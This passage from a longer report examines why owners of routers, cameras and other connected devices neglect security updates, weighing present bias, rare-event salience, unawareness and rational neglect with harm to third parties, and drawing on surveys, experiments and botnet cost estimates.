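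If the cause is optimism rather than availability, news about botnets should make little difference, because optimists already accept that botnets are common. Information about their own router might. In the Bristol survey of smart lights and locks, people who felt more vulnerable to technology gave more secure answers. This is some support for the optimism explanation, but it is indirect, because feeling vulnerable is not the same as thinking oneself more at risk than others.

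Few studies, if any, have measured how vividly owners of connected devices imagine a hijacking. The case that any of the four mechanisms affects updating therefore rests mainly on research into other risks.

### What two quiet years teach

Owners also learn about the risk from experience. Suppose an unpatched device has a 1% chance each month of causing its owner noticeable harm. About 79% of owners (0.99²⁴) would then go two years without patching and notice no harm. In a group of four friends who all did this, there would be about a 38% chance (0.99⁹⁶) that none of them had noticed any harm.

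Two years without harm are weak evidence that leaving a device unpatched is safe. If the risk of harm is 1% a month, the chance of getting through 24 months unharmed is 0.79. An owner who at first thinks this risk and no risk equally likely should therefore, after 24 months without harm, still put the chance that the risk is real at 0.79 / (0.79 + 1), or 44%. People often overestimate how much they can learn from a small sample. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked students which of two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and one with 15, would have more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would, because small samples vary more from the average. Only 21 of the 95 students chose it, and 53 thought the two would be about the same. In other problems, though, people reacted too little to evidence, so we can't tell from this research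 how much an owner would infer from two years without harm.

Decisions from experience are choices people base on outcomes they have encountered rather than on probabilities they have been told. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two kinds of choice. They gave 100 students in Israel problems with small amounts of real money at stake. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced, before making one choice that counted.

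One of the six problems resembles the choice of whether to update. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned from the buttons. Each figure comes from 25 students, but choices shifted in the predicted direction in all six problems, by an average of 36 percentage points. People tend to give a small probability too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience.

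The students who used the buttons typically made only about 15 attempts in total per problem, so many saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest, or never. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Much of the neglect therefore came from how seldom the students had happened to see the rare outcome, rather than from a failure to take it seriously.

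Recent outcomes also counted for more. Outcomes in the second half of students' attempts predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so this habit reduces its influence even on someone with a lot of experience. When the event does happen, the same habit increases its influence. Weber concludes that people worry too little about rare harms on average and too much just after one has struck. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study in which Robert Kates described people living on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience", because they treat recent floods as the worst they need to consider.

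Misjudging a risk matters most when an update is only just worth the effort. In the earlier example, an update is worth $6 and takes $5 of the owner's time. An owner who gives the risk half its proper weight values the update at $3 and skips it. An owner who has just read about the risk and gives it double weight values the update at $12. If the update were worth only $4, this second owner would value it at $8 and install it anyway.

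### Two games about updates

Psychologists have tested whether people learn from experience to put off updates, using games that simulated computer systems rather than connected devices. In the game in *Update now or later* (Rajivan and colleagues, 2020), participants did simulated work and risked a rare but large loss until they updated. They could pay a high price to update immediately or wait until the update was free. The best strategy was to update immediately.

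Participants nevertheless learned from experience to delay. Higher update costs made people delay more, and so did a greater willingness to take risks.

Research on other repeated choices suggests that caution peaks some time after a failure, although giving more weight to recent outcomes should make people most careful immediately afterwards. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes the neglect of rare events as one of the most robust findings about human decisions from experience, but also describes a "wavy" reaction after such an event. People first act as if the event had become less likely to happen again. About three decisions later this reverses, and their caution grows until 12 to 15 decisions after the event, then declines.

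Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) used a second game in two experiments, reported in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*. Participants ran a simulated system for 20 periods of ten rounds each. A security failure cost 100 points, and an update removed the risk. An update always cost 10 points for some participants, while for others it cost 10 at first but might later be free. In both versions the best strategy was to update at the first opportunity.

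Waiting for a free update can be a mistake even when the wait is short. In a hypothetical example, a failure loses 100 points and has a 5% chance of happening each round. Updating takes 10 points now, but has a 20% chance of being free next round. Waiting one round and then updating loses 13 points on average, 5 from the risk of failure (5% of 100) and 8 from the update (80% of 10).

Participants updated less and did worse when the cost of updating varied. Aharonov-Majar and colleagues found two reasons. People who had encountered free updates took longer to learn that updating immediately was best, and many behaved as if they planned to update when it became cheap but then forgot. The second reason concerns memory rather than salience, so the game supports the salience explanation less strongly than its overall result might suggest.

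Experience with a system before the choice also made people less likely to update it. Salience explains this more easily, since someone who has run the system for a while has probably seen it work well without an update. Aharonov-Majar and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to choose a standard rule for updates before they start using a system. They also found that telling people about automatic updates made them update less by hand, though this effect disappeared with experience.

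These games help separate salience from present bias. Participants paid for updates and took losses from failures within the same short session, so a preference for avoiding effort now can't explain much of the delay. They also knew that updates existed and what they did, so unawareness can't explain it either. But waiting was more tempting than it usually is for owners, because in both games an update that cost something now could become free later. Updates for home devices are normally free, and waiting saves owners effort only if a more convenient time comes.

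### Learning from harm that nobody sees

Players in the games learned of a failure as soon as it happened, but owners of routers in the SocksEscort network received no such message. If an owner notices only one hijacking in ten, a 1% monthly risk looks like 0.1%, and 98% of owners will notice no harm in two years. Most of these owners never see the failures that the players could learn from, so they should learn even less caution from experience than the players did.

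Some owners notice a problem, such as a slow connection or a blocked account, but they still have to work out the cause. Students in the experiments in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* often failed to learn which of their actions led to a penalty when the penalty was rare, even if it was severe. Information about the causes did not always help. An owner with a slow connection has many more possible causes to consider, and is likely to blame the internet provider before suspecting a vulnerability in a device.

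A delay between a decision and its result makes learning harder still, even for experienced managers. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) describes a simulation in which players invested in a company's security and saw the effects only later. Players could restart and try different decisions, but experienced managers did no better than beginners.

Even an owner who noticed every hijacking could not learn from personal experience whether updating works. In the invented example with a 3% risk for an unpatched router and a 1% risk for a patched one, 97% of owners who skip the update and 99% of those who install it will have no problem. A researcher would have to follow about 760 routers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

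The results of the games don't apply directly to homes. Owners see less harm than the players did, which should make them more careless, but they also read news reports and warnings, which may lead them to give the risk too much weight for a while. Owners also make far fewer decisions, perhaps only one a year when they hear of a router update, though each month without trouble may still add to their impression that nothing happens.

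If salience matters, researchers should find three patterns among real owners. People would neglect a device more the longer they had owned it without trouble. Owners who hadn't noticed that criminals had hijacked their device would be no more careful than anyone else. Owners who had noticed a hijacking would install the next few updates promptly and then return to neglecting them. That return to neglect would be the most informative pattern, because an owner who weighs the risk correctly might raise their estimate of the danger after an incident but would have no reason to lower it just because a few weeks had passed.

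This evidence doesn't show that neglect is always a mistake. Both games used costs and losses that made updating immediately the best strategy, and nobody has established that the same is true for the typical home router. Where updating isn't worthwhile for owners, a more vivid picture of the harm would only persuade them to waste time on it.

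## Unawareness: not knowing of the flaw, the harm or the update

Present bias and low salience explain why owners who have heard of an update might decide badly about it. Other owners may never make that decision because, unlike the players in the update games, they may not know that anything can go wrong with a new camera or that updates exist.

### Four things an owner may not know

An owner may not know that the device has a vulnerability, how a hijacking would affect the household, how it would affect other people, or that an update exists. People can know one of these things and not the others. In April 2023, the owner of an AX21 router could have read a lot about botnets and still not known that criminals were adding AX21 routers to one.

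Each gap needs a different remedy. Owners won't learn from a general warning about hackers that their own router has a flaw, so somebody has to send them a message about that model. Owners who think a hijacker could at worst slow their connection need to hear that other people's crimes may appear to come from their internet address. Hearing about the victims of those crimes will move only owners who care about strangers. Owners who don't know about an update need a notice, or a device that installs updates automatically.

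Owners who install every update to get new features are protected without knowing anything about vulnerabilities. But suppose other owners patch only if they know about the flaw, the harm to their household and the update, and that half of them know each of these, independently of the others. Then only one in eight knows all three. A campaign that taught all of them about the harm would raise this to one in four. Three quarters would still not patch, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that lack of knowledge was not the problem.

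### Nothing to discount

Discounting means giving a known harm too little weight, so an owner who has never thought about hijacking isn't discounting the risk. In the earlier example of an update worth $6, present bias reduced its value to $4.20 and low salience reduced it to $3, but an unaware owner hasn't estimated the update's value in the first place.

All three owners leave the device unpatched, but they would react differently to a change. If the manufacturer cut the time the update takes from $5 worth to $4 worth, the present-biased owner would install it, because $4.20 is more than $4. The unaware owner would not notice the change. Commitment devices would not help this owner either, because people can't schedule an update they don't know about. A single message might be enough for the unaware owner, whereas the present-biased owner already has the information it would contain.

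### What forty owners thought updates were for

The most detailed research on what owners know about updates comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute. *Smart Home Updates* (Haney and Furman, 2020) reports on interviews in early 2019 with 40 people in the Washington area who used connected devices such as cameras, thermostats and voice assistants.

People most often thought that updates fixed faults or added features unrelated to security. Only five of the 40 mentioned updates in connection with security. When asked what they did about their security concerns, only three mentioned installing updates or upgrading products. Updates were one of several interview topics, and more people might have agreed that updates improve security if an interviewer had suggested it, but owners get no such suggestion when deciding at home whether to install one.

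People's beliefs about what updates were for affected how urgent they found them. Several people whose devices had given them trouble wanted updates quickly. Others saw no need as long as the device seemed to be working, and one said, "As long as the thing works, it works." This rule is sensible for someone who thinks updates add features, but it fails for security because a router with a vulnerability still works normally. Other people couldn't judge the urgency because the manufacturer hadn't explained what the update did.

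Many also didn't know whether their devices were up to date. Some devices updated themselves, some notified the owner through the phone app or by email, and others left the owner to open the app and check. One man said of his voice assistant, "They never ask me. They never prompt me." Some people concluded from the lack of prompts that their devices updated automatically. They may have been right, but a device can also go years without an update and never prompt its owner.

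Several people also confused the phone app that controls a device with the firmware on the device itself. When interviewers asked how they learned about device updates, these people described the usual messages about updating phone apps. An owner who confuses the two could update the app every week and never update the firmware. Fassl, Neumayr and colleagues (2021), in *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices*, point out that people generally apply what they know about phones to other devices. Automatic updates on phones give people less chance to learn how updates work, which makes decisions harder on a device that doesn't update itself.

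These 40 people probably knew more than most owners. Thirty-eight had at least a bachelor's degree, 32 had set up their own devices, and nearly all had three or more. Interviews with British families in *You Just Assume It Is In There, I Guess* (2022) suggest that ordinary households think about updates even less. The families did not discuss updating as something they had to do. Three children said automatic updates were important, but only one was talking about a device other than a phone. The families worried much more about the cost of devices and keeping them working.

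### Nearly everyone says that updates matter

After the interviews, Haney and Furman surveyed 412 American adults in April 2021. Haney and Furman (2023) report that participants overwhelmingly considered updates important and urgent, but that the relationship between their views of updates and their views of security was less clear. The table shows figures for five kinds of device from *Consumer Perspectives on Loss of Support for Smart Home Devices* (Haney and Furman, 2022). Participants answered for each kind they owned.

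| Device | Updates are important | Moderately or extremely concerned about security | Concerned that support will end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security devices, such as cameras and door locks | 90% | 43% | 46% |
| Sensors, such as smoke detectors | 89% | 35% | 46% |
| Voice assistants | 86% | 38% | 45% |
| Thermostats | 85% | 33% | 44% |
| Lighting | 77% | 28% | 48% |

People can easily agree with the survey's statement that "it is important for smart home devices to be updated" without knowing what updates do. They might want new features, worry about hackers, or merely have heard that updating is a good thing. This may explain why the first column shows more agreement than the interviews, in which people disagreed about how much updates mattered. The second column suggests that many of those who agreed weren't thinking mainly of security, since far fewer people were seriously concerned about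 it.

Work experience in IT made little difference to how people answered the question about updates. It correlated with higher ratings only for voice assistants, and only weakly. If the question measured real understanding, experts' answers should have differed more from other people's.

The survey probably understates ignorance too, because it excluded people who bought one camera and forgot about it. Respondents had to have at least two of the five kinds of device and be responsible for managing them, and they owned nine connected devices on average. They also belonged to an online panel whose members had signed up to answer surveys.

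### When the support period ends

Fewer than half of the owners were concerned that the manufacturer would eventually stop supporting their device, though an owner who understands updates should be. Haney and Furman conclude that some owners don't fully understand what the end of support means.

People who rated updates as more important were no more concerned about losing support, which fits this conclusion. But nearly everyone rated updates as important, and a correlation is hard to detect when answers vary so little. People may also have been unconcerned because they trusted the company to continue, or expected to replace the device before support ended.

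Owners who were more concerned about security did tend to be more concerned about support, with correlations of about 0.3 (Kendall's τ). If we pick two owners who differ on both questions, the one more concerned about security will also be more concerned about support about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. At least some owners therefore seem to connect the two.

Haney and Furman also asked people what would concern them if support ended, and let them choose any number of answers from a list. The most common concern, chosen by 39% to 48% depending on the kind of device, was that the device would eventually stop working. Only 31% to 42% chose the loss of security updates. This is stronger evidence of a gap in knowledge, because most people didn't choose that answer even though it was on the list.

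Owners who expect a device to stop working when its support ends may leave an unsupported one connected, because they assume that a working device is still supported. Fight to Repair, a newsletter, describes a survey by the American organisation Consumer Reports in which 55% of people expected a smart television to continue working after software support ended, compared with 70% for smart kitchen appliances. Some devices do stop working, because they depend on the manufacturer's servers, but others work as before and give their owners no sign that updates have ended.

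Even owners who know that support has ended may keep the device. When Haney and Furman asked people what they would do once support had ended, about 40% of owners of security devices and sensors said they would replace them as soon as possible. For voice assistants, thermostats and lighting, the most common answer was to replace the device eventually. Between 11% and 20% said they would do nothing, and 6% to 9% weren't sure. Real figures are likely to be worse, because these people were told that support had ended, and owners at home have to find out first.

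Whether owners find out depends largely on the manufacturer. Of the 400 people who said how they wanted to hear about the end of support, 45% preferred an email, 31% a message in the device's app and 19% a letter, while 6% preferred not to hear about it. An email would miss owners whose address the manufacturer doesn't have, such as people who never registered their device or who bought it second-hand.

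Some devices are already out of date when people buy them. While writing their paper, Haney and Furman found two online listings for a new smart-home hub that its manufacturer had discontinued in 2018. A popular electronics retailer was also selling several discontinued televisions without any warning. Buyers of these devices have received no earlier notice about support, and the new packaging makes the devices seem fine.

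### How owners picture an attack

People who do think about attacks often have only a vague idea of them. *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes* (Zeng, Mare and Roesner, 2017) describes interviews with 15 people who lived with connected devices. The interviews took place in February 2017, four months after Mirai's attack on Dyn. The researchers asked each person to explain and draw how their home system worked. To avoid prompting worries, they began with general questions, such as whether the person had hesitated before buying a device, and raised security only if the person hadn't.

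Most participants in Zeng and colleagues' study had sparse ideas of what could go wrong, and those who understood the technology better often had more sophisticated ones. Participants mentioned hacking, surveillance and data collection, but most weren't concerned about these from day to day. They knew that hackers exist, so their lack of concern must have another explanation, which might be that they didn't know what hackers want. Ordinary owners probably have even sparser ideas, because the study recruited partly through online forums for smart-home enthusiasts, and about half of the participants mentioned a background in IT or computer science.

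In a more recent NIST study, *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions*, Haney, Acar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 401 Americans who used at least one of the same five kinds of device. The survey took place in February 2022, and the sample was close to representative of American adults in age, education, race and sex. When asked why they weren't concerned or why they continued to use the device despite their concerns, 31% said that their data or devices weren't interesting enough to be a target. They may have been thinking of spies rather than criminals who rent out internet connections, to whom a household's connection is useful even if its data isn't interesting.

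Other owners assume that someone else has dealt with the problem. In eleven interviews for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues found that people trusted manufacturers to protect their privacy but didn't check whether they did. In the 2022 survey, 80% of the people who answered about cameras, locks and other security devices thought that most such devices were secure, compared with 35% for voice assistants. Yet the SocksEscort network included cameras. People may be judging a device by whether it listens to them, or by whether it is sold as a security product.

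### Who says their router is up to date?

None of these NIST surveys covered routers or televisions, the devices in the SocksEscort and XCPE cases. The best evidence on those devices comes from a representative online survey of 995 people in Germany, commissioned by the consumer council of the German standards body DIN. Kettner and Lell asked each person about a router, a smartphone or a smart television (*Consumer Security-Related Knowledge and Behaviour in the Digital Environment*, 2022).

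About 90% said their device received regular updates. Of the 305 people who answered about a router, 30% said they installed updates themselves, 13% said someone else did, and 45% said the router updated automatically. Only 7% said nobody updated it, and 5% didn't know.

Neglect may be more common than the low rate these answers suggest, because Kettner and Lell did not check the routers and the NIST interviews show that some people assume a silent device is updating itself. If a third of the people who said "automatically" were wrong, another 15% of routers would be going without updates, about twice the share that owners admitted. Even a device that does update itself may not have the newest firmware. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) found that manufacturers release updates gradually and often do not send the latest version.

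Kettner and Lell asked the people who did not update why not. The most common reasons were fear that the device would stop working (26%) and not understanding what to do (25%), though these figures come from only 57 people. The survey could not show how common it was not to know about updates, because the list of possible answers, which included indifference, annoyance and lack of time, had no option for that.

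### Does knowledge go with action?

In the German survey, people who were more familiar with technical terms were more likely to say they updated their devices. So were people who owned more devices or took more precautions online, while older people were less likely to. These results are consistent with ignorance causing neglect, but they could have other explanations. People who enjoy technology may learn the terms and install updates because they enjoy it. They also find updates easier to install, so the results would be much the same if the real obstacle were difficulty. Someone can also know technical terms without knowing that their own router has a flaw.

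The 2022 American survey shows a similar pattern across devices. Of the people who answered about security devices, 73% said they understood the security risks, and they took an average of 3.0 protective measures, such as setting a password. For voice assistants, the figures were 43% and 2.0. But people who buy a security camera may have more reason to protect it. People can also be wrong about how well they understand a risk, and those who felt they understood their devices best may have been the most mistaken about them.

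A better test would compare what owners know about updates with what is installed on their devices. Researchers could ask owners whether their router has an update waiting, then read the firmware version from the router itself. If ignorance is the main cause, few owners who know about an update should leave it uninstalled.

### Not knowing or not caring

The 2022 survey comes closest to separating people who don't know from people who don't care. Haney and colleagues asked what prevented people from doing more about their security concerns. The largest group, 27%, said nothing did because they were satisfied with what they had done. Another 23% said they did not understand device security well enough, while only 9% said nothing prevented them because they weren't concerned.

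The 23% who cited a lack of knowledge and the 9% who cited a lack of concern are a poor guide to how common ignorance and indifference are, because only people who know that they lack knowledge can give it as a reason. Someone who has never heard of firmware may be satisfied with having set a password, and someone who has never heard of botnets has no reason to be concerned. The survey counts these unaware people as satisfied or unconcerned. It is also less embarrassing to admit to a lack of knowledge than to a lack of concern.

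In the same survey, Haney and colleagues described three security problems, one of which involved a botnet, and explained what a botnet was. Between 65% and 69% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about each problem, which shows that most people don't dismiss the danger once they hear of it. But the results don't show how many had thought of it before, because the survey itself told them about it.

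Researchers could get around this by first asking an open question about what could go wrong with the device, as Zeng and colleagues did, and then explaining the risk and asking how much it mattered to the owner. Owners who hadn't mentioned botnets but were alarmed to learn of them had been unaware, while those who showed no concern either time were indifferent. This wouldn't show whether the alarmed owners would then install the update.

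Some people don't know because they have reasonably decided not to find out. An owner might have to search the manufacturer's website for updates, and might value their time at $20 an hour. If an update is worth $6 to them and takes 15 minutes, or $5 of their time, to install, finding one gains them $1. If only one search in ten turns up an update, each search is worth 10 cents on average, so the owner should spend no more than 18 seconds looking. In a survey, this owner would truthfully say they didn't know about the update, but they didn't know because they had so little to gain from looking.

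## Rational neglect: the owner pays and others are hurt

Searching for or installing an update can take more time than the update is worth to the device's owner. Skipping it is then the right choice for them, and we don't need bias or ignorance to explain the neglect.

### Herley's case against security advice

Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that computer users who ignore security advice are making a sound economic choice. Experts had usually blamed laziness or tools that were too hard to use. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it, often every day, but it benefits only the people whom an attack would otherwise have harmed, usually a small fraction. The fair comparison is therefore between the average user's effort and the average harm avoided across all users, including those who would not have been harmed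 anyway. This applies the earlier condition *c* < *p* × *L* to a whole population.

One of Herley's calculations concerns phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords. Experts told users to check web addresses for signs of a fake. Herley estimates that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and supposes that each victim spends 10 hours (600 minutes) clearing up, so the average user loses 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if this stopped all phishing, users would spend 164 times as much time checking addresses as they lose to the attacks.

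Stolen money hardly changes the result, because American banks refund most of it. Even if users bore the losses themselves, the $60 million a year that Herley estimates would come to 33 cents for each of the 180 million Americans then online.

Herley thinks experts make a mistake when they weigh the effort of following security advice against the worst-case harm instead of the average harm. A phishing victim loses 10 hours, but averaged over all users, the loss is about 270 times smaller. Experts also treat users' time as if it had no value, so they keep adding advice. A US government website offered 51 security tips, each at least a page long, and people with jobs and families have to ignore most of them.

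Herley discussed passwords, phishing and website certificates, not updates, and the argument is weaker for updates because one update protects a device for a long time. Herley calculates that if 1% of users lose 10 hours each year to an attack, a daily precaution against it must take less than a second to be worthwhile. A yearly precaution could take up to six minutes, and one that protects a router for three years could take up to 18, so a ten-minute router update would be worthwhile. But a home with 24 devices, the average in Bitdefender's data, would spend four hours a year on updates if each device needed ten minutes.

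### When the harm falls on strangers

An externality is a harm that someone's choice causes to other people. (Herley uses the word in his title to mean the indirect harms of crime, including the effort users put into following advice.) Externalities matter more for hijacked devices than for most of Herley's examples, because criminals mainly use the devices against third parties.

Suppose an update takes 10 minutes to install and protects a device for one year. Without it, the device has a 2% chance of being hijacked that year, which would cause the owner 300 minutes of trouble and strangers another 300. The update removes this risk, so on average it saves the owner 6 minutes and strangers 6 minutes. The owner is better off skipping it, because installing it takes longer than the 6 minutes it saves them. But it saves 12 minutes in total, so society as a whole is better off if the owner installs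 it.

If a million owners skip this update, they gain a net 4 million minutes and strangers lose 6 million. This can happen even if none of the owners is biased, forgetful or badly informed. They aren't procrastinating either, because they would make the same choice for next week as for today, so they would have no use for a commitment device. An accurate warning about their own risk would only confirm that skipping the update was in their own interest.

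Owners would install the update if it took less than 6 minutes, or if they cared enough about strangers. An owner who values a stranger's minute at *a* times their own will install the ten-minute update if 6 + 6*a* is more than 10. This requires an *a* above two thirds, and few people care that much about someone they will never meet.

*Why Do They Do What They Do?* (Fagan and Khan, 2016) found that people's individual reasons for following or not following computer security advice outweighed social ones, and Fagan (2017) found that users rarely considered other people. This fits the externality explanation, but users may also not have known that their choices could harm others. Most owners in the 2022 American survey expressed concern once they had heard what a botnet was, but they might still not update, since that takes effort and expressing concern did not.

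Neglect that is rational for the owner may still be unacceptable. Patrick Sweeney raised this objection in a comment on *Rational Ignorance*, an early Shostack + Friends Blog post about Herley's paper. He argued that criminals collect computers to attack other systems, which makes it "genuinely irresponsible" to leave one unprotected. Herley's argument doesn't refute this objection, just as the money a factory may save by polluting a river doesn't justify the pollution.

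### What a flood costs the owners of the devices

Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the Mirai attack that knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days in September 2016. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), they estimated that the attack cost the owners of the 24,000 hijacked devices $323,973.75 in electricity and internet traffic, or about $13.50 per device.

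The cost of defending the site was much larger. Akamai, which had been protecting it for free, stopped because the flood of traffic was affecting its paying customers. It later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Each million comes to about $42 per device, three times what the owner supposedly lost. The attacker had rented the devices for a few hundred dollars in total.

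An infection probably costs most owners even less than $13.50. The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018) reports that the Berkeley team infected a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder in the laboratory. The recorder used less than 1% more electricity and the camera at least 13% more, but the extra electricity costs very little for such small devices. In half an hour, the recorder generated only 3 megabytes of traffic and the camera just over 6.

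Most of the $13.50 is therefore an estimate of what the extra traffic might cost, and the Berkeley researchers told KrebsOnSecurity that it might never appear on an owner's bill. They argued that internet providers would eventually raise their prices to cover it. But then all their customers would pay, and a hijacked camera's owner would bear only a tiny share. Owners with a data cap could have lost more. The flood peaked at 620 gigabits a second, or about 26 megabits a second from each device, enough to use nearly 12 gigabytes in an hour.

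Mirai got into these devices through factory passwords, so the study measures the cost of a hijacking rather than the cost of a missed update. The electricity and traffic would cost the same however the attacker got in. For an owner with a 2% risk of such a hijacking, a $13.50 loss means an expected loss of 27 cents. If the owner's time is worth $20 an hour, that equals 49 seconds of effort. If the only risk were that the device would be used in flooding attacks, the owner would have little reason to patch it.

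It is less clear that updating is worthwhile for society as a whole. At $20 an hour, a ten-minute update costs $3.33. If it removes a 2% risk of hijacking, the benefit exceeds that cost only if a hijacked device does more than about $167 of harm in total. For 24,000 devices, that is $4 million, roughly the size of Akamai's estimate for this one attack, and a device can take part in many attacks. But few targets are as expensive to defend as this one was. The three losses that US prosecutors named in the SocksEscort case come to only about $5 for each address the service had offered, though these were just examples and the full damage was surely higher.

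### A bank account with a known risk

Owners of real devices don't know how likely a hijacking is. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, ran an experiment in which participants knew their risk. They built a website that worked like a bank account and invited 150 American online workers to use it for five days. Some participants started with $5 and had to log in every day to keep it, while others started with $1 and earned more by logging in. At the end, participants received whatever was left in their accounts, up to $5.

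Each participant read on the site that the risk of a hacker emptying the account was 1%, 20% or 50%. Participants knew that the hacker was a program that picked accounts at random. They could protect themselves with two-factor login, which requires a code sent by text message as well as a password. They read that this would stop either 50% or 90% of attacks.

Redmiles and colleagues timed the logins and valued the time at $4.97 an hour, which they estimated such workers earn. By their figures, setting up two-factor login cost about 6.5 cents of a person's time, and each later use took 28 seconds, or about 4 cents. Five days of protection cost about 26 cents. With a 50% risk and 90% protection, the protection was worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $5 = $2.25. With a 1% risk and 50% protection, it was worth 2.5 cents. Protection was always worth more than it cost at the highest risk, and never at the lowest.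 The table shows how many people made the choice with the higher net value.

| Stated risk | Choice that paid | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Decline protection | 33% | 46% |
| Middle | Depended on the cost to the person | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | Accept protection | 63% | 75% |

In the first round, 48% of people chose correctly, and in the second, 58% did. Tossing a coin would get half of these choices right, though Redmiles and colleagues regard the results as limited rationality. In the first round, 67% of people at the lowest risk accepted protection even though it wasn't worth their time, compared with 63% at the highest risk, for whom it was worthwhile. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statistical model, in which people were more likely to accept when the stated risk was higher. In the second round, acceptance rose with risk, from 54% at the lowest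 to 75% at the highest. By then people had learned how long the logins took, though only 107 completed both rounds.

The people at the lowest risk protected themselves too much, which is the opposite of rational neglect. In the button experiment described earlier, people who read about a small probability also tended to give it too much weight. Owners at home rarely see the probability stated, so they may give it too little weight instead.

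Effort affected the choices. People who had been slow to log in during the first round were somewhat less likely to accept protection in the second. But habit mattered more, as a person's first choice alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in second choices. In the first round, the stated risk, the strength of the protection and whether people started with the $5 together accounted for about 15% of the variation in choices.

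Redmiles and colleagues also estimated the costs and savings of two-factor login for workers on the platform where they had recruited participants. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had weak passwords and a 20% yearly risk of losing a week's earnings to a hacker, and that the rest had a 1% risk. If everyone used two-factor login, every 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time to save $148. If only the workers who would save more than their time was worth used it, they would spend $32 to save $128. The risks are invented, but the example shows that advice can be bad for the average person and good for those most at risk. For connected devices, the people most at risk might be the owners of a router model that criminals are attacking.

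The experiment shows how people weigh their own costs and benefits when someone else has measured both for them. It doesn't test the externality, because nobody else lost money when a participant declined protection.

### Do prompt updaters have fewer compromises?

Neglect would also be rational if updates did little to prevent attacks. In *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security*, DeKoven, Randall and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between updates and compromise on their university's residential network. They monitored the traffic of 15,291 laptops and desktops, but not connected devices, for six months in 2018. During that time, 4.5% of the computers showed signs of compromise, such as contacting a server that controls malware.

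The compromised computers had not been slower to update. The table shows the average number of days an update took to reach the computer after its release.

| Software | Compromised computers | Clean computers |
|---|---|---|
| Updates through Windows | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Mac operating system | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| Chrome browser | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Firefox browser | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Flash Player on Windows | 3.7 | 4.2 |

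The differences for Windows and Mac could easily be due to chance. For the browsers and Flash Player, compromised computers were updated sooner by more than chance would explain, although the Firefox figure comes from only 24 compromised computers. The compromises more likely led to prompt updates than resulted from them. Among compromised computers, the average wait for a Chrome update fell from 18.9 days before the compromise to 14.2 days afterwards, and the wait for Flash Player fell from 9.9 days to one. Owners may have become more careful after a scare, as the salience explanation predicts, or cleaning the computer may have brought in newer software. DeKoven and colleagues didn't examine whether the improvement wore off.

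How people used their computers was a better guide to risk. Of the computers used for peer-to-peer file sharing, 13% were compromised, compared with 3% of the others. Users of compromised computers also visited more gaming sites and more websites in general.

These results are weaker evidence against updating than they seem. The researchers measured update speed only on computers they saw updating. More than half of the Windows computers in that group received updates on the day of release, and few computers updated late enough to show the effects of long neglect. The paper's counts also imply that 55 of the 1,209 Windows computers never seen updating (4.5%) were compromised, compared with 7.5% of the others. But some of those 1,209 may have updated elsewhere, or spent so little time on the network that the researchers missed both their updates and their compromises.

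Earlier research was more favourable to updating. DeKoven and colleagues cite two studies, one of about 5,000 computers and one of more than 600,000 company computers, that linked poor updating to infection. A third study, of 400,000 Windows computers, found that patching faster brings limited benefit when new versions keep introducing flaws.

Updates could remove a larger share of the risk on routers than on these computers. A student can download malware onto a fully updated laptop, but people don't browse the web or share files on a typical home router, so attackers have to get in some other way, often through a known flaw or a weak password.

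### Can owners weigh what they don't know?

Owners seldom know *p* or *L*, so they can hardly have compared *p* × *L* with the effort. Herley admits that experts don't know these numbers either. For example, nobody could say how many accounts criminals had broken into because of weak passwords. But Herley argues that users have learned something from ignoring the advice. Most came to no apparent harm, so their behaviour may reflect the true risk better than the experts' worst cases do.

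But owners can't reliably judge the risk from their own experience, because most notice no harm for years whether or not they update. They could hardly tell a yearly risk of 2% from one of 0.2%, although the update is worth 6 minutes of their time at the higher risk and 36 seconds at the lower.

Skipping an update can be the right choice for an owner even if they never weighed the costs and benefits. It is harder to show that people skip updates because they have weighed them. In a survey of 902 people, *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection* found that people gave up protective habits that seemed inconvenient or of little value. Fagan found that people who ignored security advice generally thought ignoring it was less risky than people who followed it did. Both results would fit people weighing costs and benefits, but people would also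 give these answers if they underestimated a risk because it is hard to picture, or if they made up a reason afterwards.

If criminals start attacking a particular router, an owner who weighs the risk will update once they hear of it, but an owner who skips updates out of habit will keep skipping them.

### Rare harms that are very large

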